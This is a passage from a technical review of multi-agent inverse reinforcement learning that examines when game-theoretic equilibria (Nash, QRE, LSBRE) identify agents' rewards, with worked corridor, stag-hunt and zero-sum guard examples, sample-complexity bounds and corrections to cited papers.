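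The argument also applies to the LSBRE. Each agent's softmax distribution over actions, given the others' current actions, stays the same, so the turn-taking chain and its stationary distribution stay the same too.

For example, suppose that γ = 1 and that robots move to a "passed" state when they pass, where each receives 1 before the game ends. If Φ₁ is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, robot 1 receives its 1 at the moment of passing and nothing afterwards. If Φ₂ is −5 there and 0 elsewhere, robot 2 loses 5 at the moment of passing and receives 6 afterwards. Both robots behave as before. But an analyst who saw only the rewards for the meeting itself would conclude that robot 1 wants to pass and robot 2 wants to block, although their true rewards are identical. The potential has to be zero once the game is over, because no later step could cancel it.

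Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this by a different method and added a converse: if an extra reward F(s, s′) does not have the form of potential shaping, it changes the equilibria of some game. In their construction, player 1 can go from one state to another directly or through a third state. If F adds Δ more in total for the detour than for the direct route, the construction sets the true reward for the direct route to Δ/2. Player 1 then prefers the direct route by Δ/2 without F and the detour by Δ/2 with it.

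By the converse, potential shaping is the only change of reward that preserves the equilibria in every game. Many other changes may preserve the equilibria of a particular game, so the class of rewards that explain a given log is usually larger than the shaped versions of one reward. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even a potential that changes over time preserves the Nash equilibria. What the agent gains on entering a state still cancels what it loses on leaving, provided both amounts use the potential at the time the agent is there.

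Yu and colleagues correctly say that the result of Devlin and Kudenko extends to LSBRE, but the inequality they use to argue for it omits the entropy term. Under that inequality, no agent can increase its expected reward by departing from its conditional policy in the LSBRE. In the corridor at λ = 4, that policy matches the partner's side with probability 0.982, so a robot could increase its expected reward from 0.982 to 1 by always matching. With the entropy bonus included, the LSBRE policy is worth 1.005 and always matching is worth 1, so the inequality holds. It still holds after shaping, which changes both sides by the same amount. In games with incompatible conditionals, even the corrected inequality can fail, but the argument from the softmaxes does not rely on it.

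### Scale

As with a single agent, behaviour in a game depends on λ and the reward only through their product. If we multiply the equations for the value functions by λ, they become

λQᵢ(s, a) = λrᵢ(s, a) + γ E[λVᵢ(s′)] and λVᵢ(s) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) λqᵢ(s, aᵢ) + H(πᵢ).

The reward appears only as λrᵢ, and the softmax uses only λqᵢ.

Fixing λ at 1 does not affect predictions of behaviour in the same game, but it makes rewards hard to compare between agents. If one robot's learned reward for passing is twice the other's, its true reward may be twice as large, or the true rewards may be equal and the first robot may make fewer mistakes. Adding up the learned rewards to measure the agents' total welfare would therefore give more weight to the robot that makes fewer mistakes.

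A Nash equilibrium determines even less about the rewards, because multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the best responses unchanged. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on reward shaping, claims that in deterministic games one can replace an agent's reward with any other that puts outcomes in the same order, without changing the set of Nash equilibria. This holds as long as the other agents' policies are also deterministic. When the others randomise, an agent has to compare average rewards, which depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. For example, suppose the robots get a reward of 1 for passing on the left and 1.1 for passing on the right. Raising the 1.1 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but in the Nash equilibrium where both robots randomise, the probability of keeping left rises from 52% to 91%.

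### Dependence on the other agents' actions

Suppose each robot in the corridor can keep left, keep right or stop. Robot 1 then has nine unknown payoffs r₁(a, b), one for each combination of its own action a and robot 2's action b. In a QRE, any two of its actions satisfy

log π₁(a) − log π₁(a′) = λ Σ π₂(b) (r₁(a, b) − r₁(a′, b)),

where the sum runs over robot 2's actions. Only two of these equations are independent, because robot 1 has three probabilities that add up to 1. Seven dimensions remain free. One is a constant added to all nine payoffs. The other six shift payoff between robot 2's actions in a way that leaves the average for each of robot 1's actions the same.

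If the demonstrations come from an LSBRE with compatible conditionals, there is a separate comparison for each action of robot 2:

log π₁(a | b) − log π₁(a′ | b) = λ (r₁(a, b) − r₁(a′, b)).

This gives two equations for each of robot 2's three actions, or six in total. The three remaining dimensions form a free function c(b) of robot 2's action, which describes how much robot 1 gains or loses from what robot 2 does, regardless of robot 1's own action.

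| Observed behaviour | Constraints on one robot's nine payoffs | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Nash equilibrium | 2 inequalities | 9 |
| Nash equilibrium in which both robots use all three actions | 2 equations, which hold if all payoffs are zero | 7 |
| QRE with known λ | 2 equations | 7 |
| LSBRE with known λ and compatible conditionals | 6 equations | 3 |

The gap widens with more agents. With ten agents and five actions each, every agent has 9,765,625 payoffs. A QRE gives 4 equations for these payoffs and an LSBRE gives 7,812,500, which still leaves 1,953,125 dimensions free.

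The extra equations from an LSBRE hold only if the agents' choices respond to one another's current actions. If the data come from a QRE, assuming an LSBRE leads to the false preference for one side described earlier.

The choice of the free function c(b) can determine whether a game is a social dilemma. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. If we subtract 3 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates, both get 0 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. In both games, defecting always gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, so the players behave identically under Nash equilibrium, QRE and LSBRE. But mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection in the original game and worse in the altered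 one, so we cannot tell from their play whether they need help to cooperate.

In a game with several steps, an agent's current action may affect which states come next, and therefore what the others do later. A free function of the others' actions has to compensate for this. If the conditionals are compatible and λ is known, the rewards that explain agent i's behaviour in an LSBRE are exactly those of the form

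rᵢ(s, a) + u(s, a₋ᵢ) − γ E[ū(s′)],

where rᵢ is the true reward, u is any function of the state and the others' actions, and ū(s) is the average of u over the others' policies in state s. The reason is that the softmaxes determine Qᵢ(s, a) except for an amount u(s, a₋ᵢ) that is the same for all of agent i's actions. This amount raises the value of each state by ū(s) on average, and one obtains the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Qᵢ. If u depends only on the state, the formula reduces to potential shaping with Φ = −u.

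### Feasible rewards for a Nash equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the observed policies form an equilibrium. For Nash equilibria, they extend the conditions of Lin and colleagues from two players to any number. When the policies and transition rules are fixed, these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, therefore gives another feasible reward, and the zero reward is always feasible.

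Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt to illustrate how large the set of feasible rewards can be. Suppose an observer sees both hunters hunt stag. The observer can conclude only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. Either hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare can be anything. The table compares a true game with two rewards that they give as feasible. Each cell lists hunter 1's payoff, then hunter 2's.

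| Outcome | True game | Feasible reward A | Feasible reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only hunter 1 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only hunter 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Deterministic Nash equilibria | Both stag, both hare | Both stag | Both stag, only hunter 1 stag, only hunter 2 stag |

Under reward A, hunting stag is best whatever the partner does, so the hunters don't need to coordinate. Under reward B, the worst outcome is for both to hunt hare, and hunting different animals is an equilibrium.

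This ambiguity is worse than in the single-agent case. All optimal policies of a single agent have the same value under a given reward, so it does not matter which one is computed. In a game, a feasible reward can have additional equilibria that are bad under the true reward. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore measure the quality of a recovered reward by the Nash gap of the resulting behaviour, which is the most any agent could gain under the true reward by deviating alone. For example, if solving reward B produced the equilibrium in which only hunter 1 hunts stag, the Nash gap would be 3, because hunter 2 could raise its true reward from 0 to 3 by hunting stag too.

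Freihaut and Ramponi also give an explicit formula for the feasible rewards of a deterministic equilibrium. As printed, it fixes agent i's reward when other agents deviate, which contradicts their own stag-hunt example. The definition of Nash equilibrium implies the following instead, for any function Vᵢ of the state:

- If every agent plays its equilibrium action, agent i's reward is Vᵢ(s) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)].
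- If only agent i deviates, its reward is at most Vᵢ(s) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)].
- If any other agent deviates, agent i's reward can be anything.

The function Vᵢ accounts for potential shaping. The last case covers most joint actions when there are many agents. With ten agents and five actions each, it leaves all but 5 of the 9,765,625 rewards in each state unconstrained.

To get a single reward for their experiments, Freihaut and Ramponi draw a random reward and look for a feasible one near it that makes the loss from deviating as large as possible. In the last case, the observations do not restrict the rewards, so the random draw can largely determine them.

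Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a narrower definition, under which a feasible reward must support every Nash equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt, the true game has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts stag a quarter of the time. Under the narrower definition, the three equilibria together would imply that a hunter gains from matching the partner's choice, and gains three times as much when the partner hunts stag as when the partner hunts hare. But an observer usually sees only one equilibrium and cannot work out the others without the rewards. They add that finding even one Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general-sum Markov games.

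### Feasible rewards under entropy regularisation

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to entropy regularisation to reduce this ambiguity. They consider two players with policies μ and ν and treat player 2 as part of player 1's environment. The softmax implies that the expected return of player 1's action a is V(s) + log μ(a | s)/λ. This return is also the average reward for a plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so

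Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = log μ(a | s)/λ + V(s) − γ Σ ν(b | s) E[V(s′) | s, a, b],

where both sums run over player 2's actions b. A reward is feasible for player 1 exactly when some function V satisfies this equation for every state and action. Freihaut and Ramponi obtain the equivalence by applying a single-agent theorem of Cao and colleagues (2021).

The left side is an average, so the equation does not determine the individual rewards. For each of player 1's actions, one can choose the rewards against all but one of player 2's actions freely and then solve for the last. Requiring the game to be zero-sum does not remove this freedom. In a one-shot game with three actions each, the two players would share nine unknown payoffs, and their policies would give four equations. (Freihaut and Ramponi reach the same conclusion, although their general formula overstates the number of unknowns.)

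They then return to the stag hunt with hunters who hunt stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89, at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Let A be the payoff when both hunt stag, D the payoff when both hunt hare, B the payoff to a lone hare hunter and C the payoff to a lone stag hunter. Write x = A − B for what a hunter gains by choosing stag when the partner hunts stag, and y = D − C for what it gains by choosing hare when the partner hunts hare. The two policies give two equations:

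0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58 and
0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, though the paper prints B − A as 3 instead of −3. A hunter therefore gains by matching the partner's choice, which rules out rewards A and B in the table. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that entropy regularisation prevents such cases.

However, the conclusion depends on their assumption that both hunters have the same payoffs. This assumption lets them use hunter 2's behaviour as a second equation for hunter 1's payoffs. The second equation helps only because the two values of λ differ; with equal values and equal policies, the equations would be identical. If the hunters' payoffs may differ, each hunter's behaviour gives only one equation for two unknown payoff differences. The same behaviour also fits a game in which stag is always better. For hunter 1, stag could be worth about 2.75 more than hare when the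 partner hunts stag and 1 more when the partner hunts hare. For hunter 2, the corresponding figures could be about 2.44 and 1. Even with entropy regularisation, a single observed equilibrium can therefore fail to determine which kind of game the agents are playing.

Even if the hunters have equal payoffs, the equilibrium does not fully determine them. The values A = 3, B = 0, C = 4 and D = 5 satisfy the equations, just as the true values do, but would make both hunters prefer to hunt hare together.

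### Why randomised play tells more

When agents play deterministically, an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. With a softmax policy, the observer can also infer how much worse an action is from how often agents choose it, as with the robot that kept left in 8 of 10 meetings.

Randomness in the other agents' play also brings more payoffs into the comparison. In the deterministic stag equilibrium, hunter 1's payoffs against a hare hunter don't affect whether its policy is optimal. In a QRE, they count in proportion to the probability that hunter 2 hunts hare, which can be tiny. With the true payoffs and λ = 4, that probability is about 6 in a million in the QRE where both hunters nearly always hunt stag, so raising the payoff for hunting hare together from 1 to 1,000 would increase hunter 1's average payoff from hare by only about 0.006.

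Too much randomness is also uninformative, because at λ = 0 agents play uniformly whatever their rewards are. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and we estimate this difference from 10,000 choices with λ known. The standard error is about 0.20 at λ = 0.1 and 0.015 at λ = 2.4, which is close to the λ that minimises it. At λ = 10, the agent would probably never choose the worse action, and the choices would then be consistent with any sufficiently large difference.

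The reason the agents randomise also matters. In a Nash equilibrium, agents mix only between actions with equal average payoffs, so the frequencies do not measure how much better one action is than another. If both hunters hunt stag a quarter of the time, their behaviour is a Nash equilibrium of the true stag hunt, of the game with the sign of every payoff reversed, where the hunters want to hunt different animals, and of a game where every payoff is zero.

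### How many samples the bounds require

Freihaut and Ramponi also ask how precisely one can estimate the feasible set when the transition rules and the experts' policies are unknown. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards of at most R_max in absolute value, and a generative model, which is a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any joint action, any number of times. This gives the learner much more freedom than the fixed log that Yu and colleagues assume, although MA-AIRL can also run its own policies.

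The goal is to approximate the whole set of feasible rewards to within an error ε, which requires two conditions. First, for every truly feasible reward, the estimated set must contain a reward whose equilibrium has a Nash gap of at most ε in the true game. Second, every reward in the estimated set must have such a counterpart among the truly feasible ones. Without the second condition, an algorithm could succeed by returning every possible reward.

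When the transition rules are known, the error in the estimated reward bounds the Nash gap. If the estimated and true rewards differ by at most d at every step, the value of any set of policies differs by at most d/(1 − γ) between them. At an equilibrium of the estimated reward, no agent gains by deviating under that reward, so no agent gains more than 2d/(1 − γ) under the true one. Errors in the transition rules add a similar term.

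For deterministic Nash equilibria, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that uniform sampling over all states and joint actions succeeds with high probability after a number of samples of order

γ² R_max² |S| |A₁| × … × |A_N| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here |S| is the number of states and |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions. Nearly all of these samples go into estimating the transition rules, because one observation per state reveals a deterministic policy. With ten states, two agents with two actions each, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 32 million before constants. Their proof uses the faulty explicit formula, but the bound should survive the correction, because the estimated set can simply copy any reward that the observations do not restrict.

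The product of the action counts grows exponentially with the number of agents. Freihaut and Ramponi defend this by pointing out that learning a Nash equilibrium also takes exponentially many samples in the worst case.

The bound for two-player QREs also requires both experts to choose every action with probability at least Δ_min in every state, and it equals the previous bound divided by Δ_min⁴. In the corridor at λ = 4, the robots choose their less common side with probability 0.021, so the bound becomes about five million times larger. Rare actions increase the bound because recovering the reward for a particular joint action involves dividing by the probability of the opponent's action, which magnifies any error in the estimates. The QRE is still at least as informative as the deterministic equilibrium, which leaves those rewards unrestricted.

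The proof of the QRE bound contains an error. One step treats 1/(ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s)), where ν̂ is the estimated policy, as smaller than a quantity that shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. But both factors are probabilities, so the expression is always at least 1. The fourth power of Δ_min may still be right, but this proof does not establish it.

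## What assumptions make the rewards identifiable, and how much data is then needed?

Rewards are identifiable when an analyst knows enough about their form for the observed behaviour to determine the rest. The most complete results concern two-player zero-sum games, where both players' choices depend on the same payoffs. If these payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can determine the weights, provided the analyst also knows either λ or the overall size of the weights. The estimation error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of joint actions observed. These results do not cover MA-AIRL, which assumes neither known features nor opposed payoffs.

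### Linear equations for the payoffs

Suppose player 1 has m actions and plays policy μ, while player 2 has n actions and plays policy ν. If they choose actions a and b, player 1 receives Q(a, b) and player 2 receives −Q(a, b). Taking logarithms of the QRE's softmax equations and subtracting the one for a reference action, here action 1, Liao and colleagues obtain

log μ(a) − log μ(1) = λ Σ ν(b) (Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)) for each other action a, and
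log ν(b) − log ν(1) = −λ Σ μ(a) (Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)) for each other action b,

where each sum runs over the opponent's actions. With unlimited data, an observer knows μ and ν. If the observer also knows λ, only the payoffs are unknown, and the equations are linear in them. There are m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, which leaves at least (m − 1)(n − 1) + 1 dimensions free. With ten actions each, that is 82 of 100.

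Liao and colleagues close this gap by assuming that Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ, where φ(a, b) lists d known features of the joint action and θ contains d unknown weights. The equations then take the form

Xθ = y/λ.

Each row of X gives the average change in the features when a player switches from its reference action to another, with the sign reversed for player 2. The vector y contains the differences in log-probability. The weights θ are unique exactly when X has rank d, because otherwise some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, and adding it to θ leaves every equation intact. Uniqueness therefore requires at most m + n − 2 features.

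If the game is not zero-sum, player 1's behaviour gives no equations for player 2's reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) states that identifying player 2's reward then requires player 2's own n − 1 equations to have rank d. Without known features, every joint action needs its own weight, so d = mn, which exceeds n − 1, and the condition can never hold.

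### A worked example

Suppose robot 1 is still trying to pass through the corridor, but robot 2 is now a guard trying to block it. Robot 1 receives θ₁ for passing, plus θ₂ if it keeps left, perhaps because the left side is smoother. The guard receives the negative of robot 1's reward. With λ = 1, θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, the game has a unique QRE, in which robot 1 keeps left with probability p ≈ 0.625 and the guard keeps left with probability q ≈ 0.378.

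An observer who knows these probabilities, the features and λ can write down two equations:

- Robot 1's choices imply (2q − 1)θ₁ + θ₂ = log(p/(1 − p)), or −0.245θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.51.
- The guard's choices imply −(2p − 1)θ₁ = log(q/(1 − q)), or −0.25θ₁ = −0.50.

The guard's equation gives θ₁ = 2, and substituting this into robot 1's equation gives θ₂ = 1. Robot 1's behaviour alone would give only one equation for the two weights. Under the zero-sum assumption, the guard's behaviour also gives information about robot 1's reward.

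Suppose θ₂ = 0. The game becomes matching pennies, and both robots choose between their two actions with equal probability, whatever θ₁ is. The guard's equation becomes 0 × θ₁ = 0, so X has rank 1 and θ₁ can take any value. The rank therefore depends on how the players behave as well as on the features. An observer can still check the rank, because X contains only the features and the observed probabilities.

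### Estimating the weights

With a finite record, Liao and colleagues proceed in two steps:

1. They estimate μ and ν by the frequency of each action.
2. They substitute these frequencies into X and y and choose the θ that minimises the sum of squared errors in the equations.

They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the squared error of the estimated payoffs, summed over all joint actions, is at most of order

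(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N.

It therefore takes about four times as much data to halve the error, or to keep the total error constant when both players have twice as many actions.

The constants this formula omits can matter more than the action counts. One depends on how close X is to losing rank. In the guard example, 10,000 meetings give a standard error of about 0.11 for θ₁. If keeping left is worth only 0.1 instead of 1, robot 1 keeps left with probability 0.5125, and the standard error rises to about 1.1, more than half the true value. Reducing it to 0.11 again would take about a hundred times as many meetings.

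Rare actions are also a problem because taking logarithms magnifies errors in small frequencies, and an action that never appears in the record has no finite estimated log-probability. Bergerault and colleagues note that the error bound depends on the inverse of the smallest action probability, which can be of order n exp(2λS) when the features have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most S. With ten actions and S = 1, this inverse is about 27 at λ = 0.5 but about 30,000 at λ = 4.

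Liao and colleagues tested their estimator at λ = 0.5 in a game with two features, where one player had four actions and the other had six. They used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observations and repeated each test 100 times. The errors in the estimated weights and payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/√N.

### When the rank condition fails

If X has rank below d, least squares has no unique solution. Liao and colleagues then compute a confidence set, which contains every θ that nearly solves the estimated equations:

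‖Xθ − y/λ‖² ≤ κ and ‖θ‖² ≤ M.

The limit M keeps the set bounded, and the tolerance κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a suitable κ, the set contains all feasible weights with high probability. Its Hausdorff distance from the true feasible set (the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The right κ depends on the smallest action probabilities, which the observer must estimate. In their experiments, Liao and colleagues simply set κ to 1,000/N.

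For the coin-tossing robots, the set shrinks towards θ₂ = 0 with any θ₁ between −√M and √M. The observer learns that robot 1 does not prefer either side, but not whether it wants to pass. If one needs a single answer, Liao and colleagues suggest choosing the shortest θ. Here that is θ = 0, which means neither robot prefers any outcome to another.

They also simulated a game with six actions for each player and six features. This game gives ten equations for the six weights, which they nevertheless describe as only partially identifiable. The estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the QRE computed from them converged to the true QRE. This is possible because a zero-sum game has only one QRE, so any payoffs that fit the observed policies have those policies as their QRE.

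### Markov games

In a Markov game, the value Q_h(s, a, b) takes the place of the payoff at each time step h and state s. Liao and colleagues assume that these values are linear in known features, with weights θ_h that all states share at a given step. With S states there are S(m + n − 2) equations per step, so a state in which the players toss coins does no harm if other states supply the missing information. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step:

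1. Estimate both policies in each state from the frequencies of the actions.
2. Solve for θ_h, or for a confidence set, to obtain Q_h.
3. Compute the value of each state as the expected Q_h plus player 1's entropy bonus minus player 2's.
4. Estimate the expected value of the next state by ridge regression on the recorded transitions. (Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.)
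5. Subtract γ times this expected value from Q_h to obtain the reward.

The bound for this algorithm requires every state to occur with at least some fixed probability at every step. After T recorded episodes, the distance between the true and estimated sets of rewards is of order (S(m + n) + √(Sd))/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. A game with twice as many states can therefore need four times as many episodes. A variant of the algorithm fits the policies by maximum likelihood, using features of states and actions. It also works when some states are rarely visited, but it bounds only the average error over the states the players visit.

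Liao and colleagues also give a rank condition under which the reward in a Markov game is unique, but it conflicts with their assumption that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so some fixed combination of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Adding a multiple of that combination to θ_h shifts every value by the same amount, which changes no policy. The rank can therefore be at most d − 1. If only this one dimension is missing, the observer still knows the reward at each step up to a constant that does not affect behaviour.

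The simulated Markov game had four states, five actions for each player, six time steps and two features, again with λ = 0.5. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. The policy error measures how far the QRE under the estimated rewards is from the true QRE.

| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
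| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, the policy error falls by a factor of 2.9, close to the predicted √10 ≈ 3.2. The reward error falls by a factor of only 1.7 and appears to level off. This suggests that part of the reward stays undetermined, although Liao and colleagues take the results as confirmation that their reward estimates are consistent.

### Estimating λ together with the rewards

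So far the observer has known λ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop this assumption for zero-sum games. Since behaviour depends only on the product λθ, they assume instead that the observer knows the length of θ, which they call C. Their estimator adds one step to that of Liao and colleagues:

1. Solve the equations by least squares with λ = 1, which gives an estimate of λθ.
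2. Divide the length of this estimate by C to obtain λ, and divide the estimate by λ to obtain θ.

In the guard example, the equations give λθ = (2, 1), which has length √5 ≈ 2.24. An observer who knows that θ has length 1 concludes that λ ≈ 2.24 and θ ≈ (0.89, 0.45).

Virk and colleagues prove that λ and θ are unique exactly when X has rank d and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The second condition is redundant, because if X has rank d, uniform play implies θ = 0, which the known length of θ rules out. They also prove that the errors in θ and in the temperature 1/λ shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as long as every action has at least some minimum probability.

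The information about λ comes entirely from C, the assumed length of the weight vector. An observer who sets C to twice its true value gets weights twice too large and a λ half its true value, and fits the data equally well. The ratios between the weights don't change. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in games with 20 actions per player and eight features, where they varied C from a tenth to ten times its true value. Setting C to 1 is also arbitrary, because measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 100. To choose C, the observer needs outside evidence about the stakes, such as how much money the players can win.

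The main comparison used random games with ten actions per player, five features, λ = 0.5 and a θ of length 1. The table gives the error in θ after 10,000 observations, averaged over 50 trials.

| Method | λ used | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | Estimated, with the length of θ known | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.5 (the true value) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.503 |
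| Liao and colleagues | 0.25 | 1.045 |

The two large errors come almost entirely from the wrong scale. Assuming λ = 1 makes the estimated weights half as long as they should be, an error of 0.5, and assuming λ = 0.25 makes them twice as long, an error of 1. Virk and colleagues stress that their method matches the one with the true λ without being given λ, but it is given the true length of θ, which fixes the scale just as well.

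If the error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, reducing it from 0.12 to 0.012 would take about a million observations. More rational players could require many more, because they would choose some actions rarely. The players in these games were so noisy that most of their ten actions would have had probabilities between about 7% and 14%, so hardly any were rare.

For Markov games, Virk and colleagues assume that the transition rules are known and that the values Q are linear in known features. With K samples in total, they bound the errors in θ, 1/λ and the rewards by a quantity of order

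√(S(m + n) log(S/δ) / K).

They tested this in a game with eight states, five actions per player, six features, γ = 0.9 and λ ≈ 0.67. The errors in θ and the rewards fell roughly as K^(−0.52), and those in 1/λ as K^(−0.54). When they estimated the transition rules from the data, which their theorem does not cover, the reward error still fell roughly as K^(−0.48). However, they drew the same number of samples in every state, whereas recorded play visits some states far more often than others and would probably give worse estimates for the rare ones.

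Two of their assumptions are harder to justify here than in one-shot games. The first is that the length of the weight vector in Q is known. Q includes future rewards and entropy bonuses, so an observer could hardly know this length without already knowing the rewards and λ. The second is the rank condition, which rules out potential shaping by assumption. Adding a function of the state to Q changes no policy, so X can have rank d only if no combination of the features is a function of the state alone. The random features in the simulation meet this condition, but a natural feature such as a player's current distance from its goal does not.

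### Several environments, and rewards that depend only on the state

Watching the same agent in several environments can replace assumptions about features. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between two doors and then receives the reward of the room behind the chosen door. Let x be the extra reward for opening door A instead of door B, and let y be how much more the room initially behind A is worth than the other room. At λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing A equal x + γy. If they are 2 with γ = 1, the agent may like the door, the room, or both. If someone then swaps the rooms, the log-odds become x − y, and if these are −2, then x = 0 and y = 2. Changing the discount factor instead also works. With the original rooms and γ = 0.5, log-odds of 1 would again give x = 0 and y = 2.

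*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2021) proved that observing a single entropy-regularised agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can determine its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) expressed the requirement on the environments as a rank condition. Each environment has S unknown values, one for each state. Subtracting one environment's softmax equations from the other's eliminates the reward and leaves linear equations in the 2S unknown values. These equations must have rank 2S − 1, because a constant added to the reward always remains undetermined. With only one environment, one can still use least squares to select a reward from those that fit, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized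 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for this method.

These theorems concern one agent, and neither Liao and colleagues nor Virk and colleagues extend the results on several environments to games. In a QRE, though, each agent solves a single-agent problem in which its true reward is averaged over the others' actions. If the true reward does not depend on those actions, averaging leaves it unchanged, and the single-agent theorems apply to each agent separately. If it does depend on them, a new environment usually changes the others' policies and therefore the averaged reward. The theorems then no longer apply, because they require the same reward in both environments.

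The same reasoning covers rewards that depend only on the state, and so not on the other agents' actions. Cao and colleagues also give conditions for this case. An observer who knows the transition rules and all policies can infer from differences in an agent's log-probabilities how much the agent values the states its actions make more likely. In the earlier discussion of MA-UITD, a robot's preference for the left yielded the correct reward for passing in this way.

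Even when a reward depends on the others' actions, variation in their behaviour is informative. Suppose robot 1 belongs at different times to a pair that keeps left and a pair that keeps right, each playing the corresponding QRE at λ = 4. Let x be what it gains by going left instead of right when its partner goes left, and y the same gain when its partner goes right. The two records give

0.979x + 0.021y = 0.958 and
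0.021x + 0.979y = −0.958,

so x = 1 and y = −1, and robot 1 wants to match its partner. In general, a partner with n actions has to show n linearly independent policies. The observer must also know which pair produced each record. How much robot 1 gains from its partner's choice regardless of its own still remains unknown.

### How close these conditions are to MA-AIRL's uses

The zero-sum assumption can be relaxed to cover players who share a reward. The rank condition requires both players' behaviour to depend on the same unknown weights, which is still true in that case, and only the sign of player 2's equations changes. Two of Yu and colleagues' three tasks have shared rewards, so an analyst who knew this could combine the agents' equations, which MA-AIRL does not do.

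Combining the agents' equations helps identify the reward only if their situations differ. Suppose two cooperating robots share a reward of θ₁ for passing plus θ₂ for each robot that keeps left. If both keep left with probability 0.979 at λ = 4, each robot's behaviour gives the same equation, 0.958θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.958. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for keeping left satisfies it, and so does a reward of 0 for passing and 0.958 for keeping left.

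Assuming that the features are known is a more serious restriction. In the particle worlds, an analyst could list distances between agents and landmarks, and MA-UITD's high correlations with distance features suggest how much this helps. But one reason to use MA-AIRL is that its neural networks do not require a list of features. A sufficiently flexible network can assign a separate reward to every joint action in every state, and d is then too large for the rank condition to hold.

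An incomplete list of features is hard to detect. When Virk and colleagues withheld one of five features from their estimator, its error in the direction of the weights still decreased with more data. However, they measured this error against the best approximation possible with the other four features. The estimator approached that approximation, which can still be wrong about what the players want.

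Road users fit these conditions less well. A cyclist and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision, but each also wants to go first, so their rewards are neither shared nor opposed. Some applications that Liao and colleagues propose have the same problem. One is price-setting by competing firms, and they cite work on pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level. If both firms profit from high prices, the game is not zero-sum.

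People may also differ in λ, but both zero-sum methods assume that the players share one value. Suppose the guard has λ = 2 and robot 1 has λ = 1, with θ = (2, 1) as before. Robot 1 keeps left with probability 0.585, and the guard does so with probability 0.336. An observer who assumes λ = 1 for both would estimate θ as about (4.0, 1.7). Rescaling cannot correct this estimate, because the ratio of its weights is 2.4 instead of 2.

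## Do recovered rewards work with new partners or in a changed environment?

A recovered reward can fail in a new setting if the recordings did not determine a part of the reward that matters in that setting. For a single agent, under certain conditions, a reward that depends only on the state works in every environment. With several agents, a reward that explains the recorded behaviour perfectly can still fail when one partner is replaced. Recordings with different partners can help even when more recordings with the same partner do not.

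### A single agent in a changed environment

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition rule in some set. An advantage function usually fails this test. In the earlier example with two doors, an action-dependent reward can assign 2 to opening door A instead of to the room behind it. After someone swaps the rooms, an agent trained on that reward still opens door A 88% of the time and collects an average true reward of 0.24, compared with 1.76 for an agent trained on the true reward.

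The transfer theorem assumes that both the true reward and the learned reward depend only on the state. It also requires the environment to be decomposable, which means that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of linked states connects them. Under these conditions, a learned reward that reproduces the expert's policy in one environment equals the true reward plus a constant.

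The proof starts from the fact that two rewards r and r′ with the same softmax policy have Q values that differ only by some function f of the state. This implies

r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[f(s′)] − f(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so E[f(s′)] must be the same for every action in s. If transitions are deterministic, f therefore has the same value in all states reachable from s in one step. Decomposability extends this equality to all states, so both f and r′ − r are constant.

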